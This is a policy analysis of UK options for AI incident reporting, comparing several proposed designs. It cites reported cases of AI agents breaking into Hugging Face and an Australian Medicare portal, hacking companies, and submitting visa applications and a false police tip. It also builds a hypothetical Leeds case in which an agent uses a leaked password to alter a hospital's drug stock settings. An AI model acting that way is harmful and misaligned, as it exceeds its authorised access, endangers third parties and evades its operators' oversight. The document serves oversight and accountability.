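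California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet their threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline for reporting four kinds of incident. The break-in is not known to have injured anyone, so probably only the category for deception could have applied. That category is limited to deception that occurs outside tests designed to elicit it and that materially increases catastrophic risk.

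OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in. But as GovAI pointed out, the EU rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident. The investigations that took place were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered.

The committee's four examples would make a better threshold for the UK than California's list, because they would cover an agent that circumvents its safeguards even if nobody died. A British duty would also need to give someone the right to investigate, or officials could have no means of checking a company's explanation. The extra paperwork should be modest, because a company that has already written a report for the EU could send the UK government much the same document. The government could begin by asking for a copy.

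### Reports from inside the companies

A reporting duty depends on a company recognising an incident and deciding to admit to it. The committee listed insufficient protection for whistleblowers as a separate gap. Better protection would give the government another way to learn about incidents that companies withhold.

Suppose an engineer in a developer's London office finds that agents have been telling each other how to get round a network restriction. Her manager records this as an ordinary bug and decides not to report it. If she could safely contact a regulator, she would not need to prove that the agents were dangerous. She could give officials the date and the system's name, and they could then ask the company for its records. The company would also find that request harder to ignore than her complaint to a manager.

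Existing law might not protect an engineer who reveals that an AI agent broke out of a test. The kinds of wrongdoing it covers include crimes, dangers to health and safety and breaches of a legal obligation, and an escape that harmed nobody might not clearly fit any of them. If the law required developers to report such escapes, concealing one would breach a legal obligation. An engineer who revealed it would then have a much stronger claim to protection, even if Parliament did not change employment law.

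She would also need to know whom to contact. Ministers can use regulations, rather than a new Act, to add an AI regulator to the official list of bodies that receive whistleblowers' concerns. The regulator would need staff who could tell a serious warning from a misunderstanding, since an engineer on one team may not know about safeguards another team has built.

Employment contracts can discourage disclosure too. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose valuable shares as a result. In the UK, a contract can't stop a worker from making a disclosure that the law protects. But a worker who isn't sure whether a disclosure qualifies may stay silent rather than risk their career and a large shareholding.

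Most of the leading developers' engineers work in the United States, where UK employment law would not normally protect whistleblowers. These engineers could still contact a British regulator, but would have to rely on American law if their employer retaliated. Whistleblowers can reveal that a company has hidden an incident, but some speak out only after they have left, so a government could not count on them for a warning within 24 hours.

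### The human rights committee's regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights considered AI from the position of people like Ms Smith. It received over 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. It heard about systems that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

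The committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the new oversight body would regulate the whole AI supply chain. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, wanted a single regulator that would set policy, monitor performance and have "the teeth to ensure enforcement", according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026). He also proposed an emergency power to turn off data centres or AI systems.

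The human rights committee was much less specific about incidents than Byrne's committee. Its report has sections on prior approval for high-risk activities, due diligence, transparency, a regulator and AISI, but none on incident reporting. A regulator that monitors performance would still need to find out about failures, which it could do by inspecting companies, collecting complaints or requiring reports. Complaints alone would be a weak source, since people often don't know that AI is affecting them.

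Many of the harms it described would also be poorly suited to a duty to report within hours or days. A tool that rates Black prisoners as riskier than they are may do so for years without any single day's results looking like an incident. The regulator would learn more from regular figures on how the tool treats different groups. A duty designed for escaped agents would probably not produce these figures, so meeting both committees' aims would take more than one kind of report.

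The human rights committee gave the government two months, until mid-November, to reply. The government made no commitments by then, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Privacy International joined other organisations and experts in writing to the Prime Minister and the AI minister to object.

### The Prime Minister's four principles

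Burnham set out his principles for AI on 30 November, 12 days after Byrne's committee reported. According to the transcript published by Byrne, he told MPs that humans had to remain in control of the technology, and proposed:

1. control at every level, so that people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene
2. transparency about risks, with developers sharing what they know and reporting incidents rapidly
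3. independent experts who check how well developers manage the risks, and who might work inside the companies
4. an "AI for good" approach that maximises the benefits while reducing the risks

The second principle is the closest any British prime minister has come to calling for incident reports from AI developers, but Burnham did not define an incident, set a deadline or say who should receive the reports. The third principle could be just as important for reporting, because an independent expert inside OpenAI might have heard about the July outage on the day it happened.

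Burnham also read out two passages from the letter he had received the day before from de Zoete and Burnikell. In the first, AISI reported that companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development. It was highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI might eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, AISI warned, again with considerable uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

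Neither passage mentions incident reporting, but the first is a good reason to apply it inside companies. If AI systems do more of the building of their successors, more of the important failures will happen before there is a product to test or customers to report problems. Employees and outside experts working in the company might be the only people able to notice them.

The principles do not commit the government to legislation. Burnham called them the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" that would continue in the G20. The United States and China are both members, so an agreement there could reach developers that a British law could not. But G20 agreements are not legally binding, so a company could ignore one unless its government passed a law to enforce it.

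Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed much of the committee's report. However, the committee had asked for considerably more, including legislation, and neither Burnham nor Narayan has promised a bill. In September, Byrne had asked about a letter on AI regulation that Narayan had supposedly sent to Cabinet colleagues. Narayan replied that there was no such letter and enclosed an article he had written for The Times.

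The government does not appear to have formally answered *Guardrails for growth* by early December. Departments normally have two months to respond to a select committee's report, so a reply is due in mid-January 2027.

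## The designs compared: who reports, who holds the data, and whether a statute is needed

By mid-January, when ministers are due to answer Byrne's committee, they will have several designs to choose from. The designs disagree about much more than whether reporting should be compulsory. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, offer a useful way to compare them. They studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and healthcare, and identified seven choices that the designer of a reporting system has to make:

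- the goal, which can be learning how to prevent harm or holding someone accountable for it
- who submits reports and who receives them
- the type of incident, which can concern safety, rights or security
- how far the harm must have developed before anyone has to report
- whether the law compels people to report
- whether reporters are named, known only to the recipient or anonymous
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing lessons, auditing the company or taking action against it

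The types of incident overlap more than they appear to in the list. Wei and Heim treat safety as protecting people from an AI system, and security as protecting the AI system from people. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems, its developer has a safety problem and the hospital has a security problem. The developer might call AISI and the hospital might call the NCSC, so each body would have only part of the information.

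Wei and Heim divide the way harm develops into four stages. A hazard is a flaw in the system, such as an agent's readiness to use any password it finds. It becomes a "situation" once the agent has access to the internet. If the agent logs in somewhere it shouldn't and somebody stops it in time, that is a near miss. If nobody stops it, a harm event may follow.

Few of the systems Wei and Heim studied pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. People are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes to a body that can fine them. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Wei and Heim describe how the American aviation regulator addressed this by handing a voluntary reporting system to the space agency, NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can keep a reporter's identity secret. Pilots use the system to report near misses and hazards, while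 accidents go to other bodies.

Reports that companies must submit by law normally go to regulators, which can act on them. Reports from the public to regulators have also made products safer. But a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could make it look ineffective, and a body without regulatory powers has less reason to avoid them.

Reporting of near misses doesn't have to be voluntary. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) requires people to report serious ones, but it investigates without assigning blame. It is important to separate the body that receives reports from the body that punishes mistakes.

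| Choice | CLTR, 2024 | CLTR, 2025 | Ortega, 2025 | AI agent clause, 2026 | Byrne's committee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mostly learning | Emergency response | Emergency response, then new safety rules | Protecting essential services | Oversight of developers |
| Who reports | Public bodies first | AI companies | Frontier developers | Mainly deployers; regulations will decide | Frontier developers |
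| Who receives | DSIT | The government | One agency | Probably sector regulators and the NCSC | Not specified |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights and misuse | Serious security incidents | National security | Loss of oversight or control of an agent | Deception, evaded safeguards, replication, failing control |
| Stage of harm | Not specified | Serious incidents | Includes near misses | Could include near misses | Includes near misses |
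| Compulsory? | Not for private firms | Yes | Yes | Once regulations exist | Yes |
| Anonymity | Not specified | Not specified | Developer known to the agency | Not specified | Not specified; wants better whistleblower protection |
| Follow-up | Investigate and share lessons | Order companies to act | Investigate and order changes | Regulations will decide | Wants a separate power to stop models |

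The Joint Committee on Human Rights isn't in the table because it recommended a regulator without designing an incident system for it. The anonymity row has the fewest entries, even though a junior engineer is more likely to report a near miss if the report doesn't name her. The compulsory designs also tend to combine near-miss reporting with strong powers over the company. Experience in the industries Wei and Heim discuss suggests that this is difficult unless the people who receive the reports are separate from those who use the powers.

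### A near miss in Leeds

Suppose a developer in Seattle is testing an unreleased model and asks an agent to find out how much of a scarce antibiotic hospitals stock. The agent finds a supplier's password in public code and uses it to log in to the stock system of an NHS hospital in Leeds. While checking what it can change there, it lowers the level at which the system reorders the drug. A pharmacist notices the odd number the next morning and corrects it, assuming a colleague mistyped. The system holds no patient records, and the hospital never runs short. Eleven days later, an engineer in Seattle finds the login while reviewing logs.

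The table starts from the engineer's discovery and shows who would probably know about the incident under each design. Where a proposal sets no deadline, the table uses an assumed deadline of 24 hours.

| Design | After 24 hours | After 72 hours | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Developer | Hospital, if the developer emails and somebody reads it | Anyone the developer or hospital chooses to tell |
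| CLTR, 2024 | Developer | Hospital, on the same condition | The pilot database, if the hospital volunteers a report |
| CLTR, 2025 | Government, if the developer considers the incident serious | Hospital, after a government warning | Other hospitals, if officials see a wider risk |
| Ortega, 2025 | Developer only, unless the incident weakens a safety claim about a released model | The agency and the hospital, if it does | Other developers, if the agency orders changes |
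| AI agent clause | Developer, unless the regulations cover it | Hospital, if the developer tells it | Health department and NCSC, if the regulations cover intrusions by outside agents |
| Byrne's committee | Government | Hospital, after a government warning | Government, with a fuller account of the cause |

The hospital can't start the process under any of these designs, because its staff think they have corrected a typing error. It never had control of an agent, so it has not lost control of one. Only a duty on the developer would get the information out of Seattle, and Ortega's proposed duty may not apply because the model is unreleased.

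Definitions could matter as much as deadlines. The Leeds case is a near miss in the usual British sense because nobody came to harm. In the United States, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance in October that would probably class it as a "control incident" (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A control incident is a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. A control near miss comes earlier, when an event creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. If British regulations used "near miss" for the later stage, a developer could easily file the same event under different headings in the UK and the US.

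Eleven days is an optimistic estimate of how long the engineer would take to discover the incident. OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. The company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. A 24-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have shortened that delay by about four weeks, to nearly eight weeks.

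OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later and took until the following Tuesday to confirm the weakness. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email arrived. If the Seattle developer wrote to a general inbox at the Leeds hospital, the British government might be just as slow to learn of the problem, even though a public body already had the facts. A single, staffed emergency number would have saved more time in Canberra than a shorter legal deadline.

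*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its own investigation first. It also describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked for comment. A duty on developers would need to specify whether Google or the laboratory had to report, since the laboratory might have noticed first.

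### What ministers can do without an Act

Ministers can ask for information without Parliament's permission. Under the common law, a government department can do most things a private person can, provided no law forbids it and it doesn't interfere with anyone's rights. The Cabinet Office could therefore open a reporting line and agree a common form with regulators.

It could also ask developers to sign agreements. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and could propose adding a promise to report incidents within 24 hours. But these memoranda aren't legally binding. If the Seattle developer signed one and then didn't report the Leeds incident, it would risk embarrassment and a worse relationship with AISI, but not a fine.

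A contract is stronger, because a supplier that broke a reporting term could lose the contract or have to pay damages. White House memoranda issued in 2024 required government contractors to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies, as Wei and Heim note. British departments and the NHS could write a similar term into their contracts for AI products. This would be the closest ministers could get to a compulsory regime without legislation. It would not cover developers that sell nothing to the public sector, and a supplier would probably resist a term that covered its unreleased models as well as the product it was selling.

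The NHS's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch began investigating patient safety incidents in England in 2017 without its own statute, under directions from ministers. It could investigate and publish, but it had no power of its own to demand evidence and no firm legal protection for what staff told it. Parliament provided both in the Health and Care Act 2022, and a new statutory body took over in October 2023. An AI reporting office could follow the same course, but most of the people the branch needed to interview worked for the NHS, an advantage an AI office would lack.

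### What ministers can't promise

Without a statute, an office can't compel the Seattle developer to report or penalise it for staying silent. The lack of a statute can also make reporting harder for a willing developer, whose lawyers would want to know who could use the report against it, whether it had the right to share the information and who else might read it.

Hoefer points out that a candid report is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident, because it shows what the engineers knew and when. If the Leeds hospital had run out of antibiotics and a patient had died, the family could have sued, and a court could have ordered a party to produce the report even if a minister had promised confidentiality. Air accident investigators are better protected because the law shields their witness statements and certain other records unless the High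 Court orders disclosure.

Regulators can offer more limited protection. In a 2023 memorandum, the NCSC agreed to seek an organisation's consent before passing its information about a cyber incident to the ICO. The ICO agreed to give organisations that work with the NCSC some credit when it sets fines. GovAI recommends piloting "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies from some of the consequences of an incident if they report it early and candidly. A British regulator could create such an arrangement through its own enforcement policy, but only Parliament could stop a patient's family from using a report in court.

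The White House task force on advanced AI has urged American agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, by the software company Emergent. This would not prevent private lawsuits.

The Seattle developer may also not be free to share the information, because it may have promised secrecy to a customer or to an outside company that helped run the test. English law allows a defence if breaking a confidence serves the public interest, but a cautious lawyer would prefer not to rely on it at short notice. An Act that created a reporting duty could also state that a report doesn't breach any obligation of confidence.

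The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 already lets anyone give information to the intelligence services to help them carry out their functions, without breaching a duty of confidence. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so it can offer this protection, which a new office in the Cabinet Office could not. A report of an intrusion into a hospital's computers would fairly clearly relate to GCHQ's functions, but a report of a biased recruitment tool would not. An American court might also ignore the Act if a customer sued the developer in Seattle.

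### Personal data and freedom of information

Data protection law is less of an obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. A department can use personal data that it needs for its public functions, and a company can often share data because it has a legitimate interest in preventing harm. Health records need further justification. In an emergency, the ICO advises sharing what is necessary and proportionate. The first report about Leeds would need the hospital's name, the time of the login, the account and the commands the agent ran, but it could leave out the pharmacist's name.

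A statute would still make it easier for a company to decide whether to share its logs. Under UK data protection law, complying with a domestic legal obligation is a valid reason to use personal data. Under a voluntary scheme, the company has to weigh its interest against the rights of the people whose data is in the logs each time, and may remove useful details to be safe.

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 is a bigger worry for companies. It applies to government departments, and so to the Cabinet Office and AISI. Anyone in the world can request an incident report, and officials normally have 20 working days to answer, though they can refuse under several exemptions.

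| Section of the Act | What it protects | Do officials have to weigh the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about certain security bodies, including GCHQ | No |
| 24 | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 41 | Information given in confidence, if someone could successfully sue over its release | Not as a separate test, but it affects whether a lawsuit would succeed |
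| 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would harm commercial interests | Yes |
| 44 | Information that another law forbids officials to release | No |

Section 41 would probably cover much of a voluntary report, but the office couldn't guarantee this in advance. Marking the report "confidential" isn't enough, and the ICO or a tribunal may later disagree with the department. If the hospital had already described the incident publicly, for example, most of the developer's account might no longer be confidential.

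Reports could be given firmer secrecy in two ways. The office could route them through the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ and so outside the Freedom of Information Act. Section 23 of the Act also exempts what GCHQ passes to departments. This would suit reports of cyberattacks, but it would hide reports about public services from people with a good reason to see them. Alternatively, Parliament could forbid the office from releasing identifiable reports, which section 44 would then exempt from disclosure, and require it to publish anonymous summaries.

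Some public bodies may also lack the legal power to pass reports to others. A department can usually share information under the common law unless something prohibits it, but a regulator created by statute can only use the powers its statute gives it. It may need a gateway, a legal provision that permits a particular kind of sharing. The Digital Economy Act 2017 created gateways for purposes such as delivering public services and tackling fraud, but none was designed for AI incidents. Shaffer Shane suggests that a central database could eventually collect every regulator's AI reports. That would require either several changes to the law or anonymising the reports, and anonymised reports would not help the hospital in Leeds.

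So a voluntary office could open without an Act and receive useful reports from companies that wanted to help. It would be least likely to receive the reports that matter most, which come from companies that expect a lawsuit or are bound by a contract with another party.

### Who should hold the reports

Suppose the Seattle developer does send a report. How useful it is will depend on who opens it.

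The Cabinet Office could act fastest. It is responsible for AISI, and it could have the NCSC and the health department on a call within 24 hours. Within 72 hours, every NHS trust could have instructions to change the supplier's password. No regulator has that reach across government. But the Cabinet Office is also responsible for AI adoption in the public sector, so many reports would describe failures in tools it had encouraged others to buy. If regulators sometimes avoid collecting bad news about themselves, a department that has to defend its ministers in Parliament would be at least as tempted to. A department's unit can also disappear in a reorganisation. DSIT, which CLTR wanted to hold the reports, lasted about three years.

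AISI would understand the report best. It might already have tested an earlier version of the model, and within 72 hours its staff could tell the hospital whether the agent had probably copied anything or left a way back in. After a month it might know whether other developers' agents behaved in the same way. It is also the closest British equivalent to NASA's role in aviation, because it is a technical body that can't punish anyone. But it is less independent than NASA, because it relies on developers for the models it tests, while NASA's space work doesn't depend on airlines.

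Existing regulators could keep their own reporting channels and adopt a shared format. CSET's proposal, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), drew on reporting systems in other sectors. Wei and Heim cite it for the idea of one reporting standard across government, industry and non-profit organisations. The best argument for this arrangement is that information about AI failures is scattered.

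Using several reporting channels can add both reports and detail, as it has in American aviation. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the aviation regulator's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that other sources had also submitted. Similarly, a British hospital, a software supplier and a patient could report different parts of one AI failure.

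In the Leeds case, though, a shared format would achieve almost nothing. The hospital doesn't know there is anything to report, and none of the existing regulators clearly has the developer's test laboratory in its remit, so the health department might still have no report after a month. A shared format organises reports, but another rule is needed to get developers to submit the ones that only they can write.

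Parliament could give a new regulator every power that the other candidates lack. It could let the regulator demand a first notice within 24 hours, order the developer to preserve its logs within 72 hours, and require an independent explanation after a month. It could also protect reporters from liability and permit sharing with the NCSC and AISI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted its regulator to cover the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott reported, so the same body could deal with the supplier whose password the agent found.

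Part of the objection is that a new regulator would take time to set up. The health safety investigators needed about 17 months after Royal Assent to open as a statutory body, even with an existing organisation to build on, and ministers have not yet introduced an AI bill. A new regulator would also have the most trouble getting reports of near misses, because engineers would have to report their own mistakes to the body that fines their employer. Parliament could reduce this problem with a separate investigation branch and a barrier like the one planned for self-driving vehicles, but this would require a larger organisation.

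### Developers outside the UK

Parliament can apply a reporting duty to companies abroad, as the NIS regime already does, but enforcing it is harder. If the Seattle developer has neither staff nor customers in the UK, a British regulator can write to it but has little practical way to make it respond.

Criminal law doesn't help much. Fischer and Presta write that companies are mostly not responsible when their agents break out and hack others, because the main American hacking law requires proof that the attacker intended to gain access without authorisation. The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends on a person's intention and knowledge, and nobody in Seattle meant to enter a hospital system.

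The EU's experience is somewhat more encouraging. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, although it is unclear whether the law required this. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack. Cybersecurity breaches do count under the European Commission's guidance, but that guidance isn't binding. The AI Office judged the report insufficient and was able to open an investigation because it has legal powers over developers that sell in the EU. Britain has a smaller market, so it would have less leverage from withholding market access when it asked for reports.

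The US government has the most influence over American developers. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration's AI framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by models before the models were released. The administration changed its tone on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

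The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, responded that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), describes this process as "not optional" but does not set out penalties or explain how officials would enforce the demand.

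The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It relies partly on an accord that AI chief executives signed in September, which President Trump has called "morally binding". No clear federal law requires companies to report such incidents. No breakout has clearly met the threshold in the state laws of California, New York or Illinois, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in 2027.

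Legally, the White House is in much the same position as a British minister who asks for reports without an Act, but it has far more ways to penalise companies that refuse. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the task force who is building the reporting system, has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The British government buys less from these companies and doesn't control their exports, so the same demand from London would probably have less effect.

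Under the American demand, the White House would know about the near miss in Leeds within hours of the engineer's discovery if the developer complied. The hospital might hear soon afterwards, because the task force told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", which could reasonably include a foreign victim. The rest of the statement is about protecting American systems and people. In it, the task force asks companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement but doesn't mention foreign governments, so British ministers could still be relying on the hospital to tell them after 72 hours.

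A warning might reach Britain faster through the intelligence agencies. According to Hoefer, the October guidance provides channels for sharing incidents and near misses with three American bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's closest foreign partner. If the developer used that channel, the NSA could warn the NCSC the same day. But using the channel is voluntary, and the NSA would decide what to share. Britain would also be depending on a government that had restricted British access to American models weeks earlier.

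None of this would reach a Chinese developer. Wei and Heim note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal content to the Chinese authorities, but that duty doesn't extend to telling a British hospital that an agent has entered its stock system. Britain would have to rely on victims to notice intrusions by these developers' agents and on the NCSC to trace them. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to the company behind it, which would help most in these cases, provided the agent's operator adopted them.

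California's law has served as a model for New York and Illinois. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. If each government wrote its own form, the Seattle developer could face a dozen versions of the same questions in its first week. It would be more practical to request that reports in the American system state whether an incident affected anyone abroad, and that those that did be sent to the government concerned.

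Michael's system isn't finished. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the US government should handle advanced AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The period ends in mid-February 2027, so British officials have about ten weeks to ask that the form include that question.
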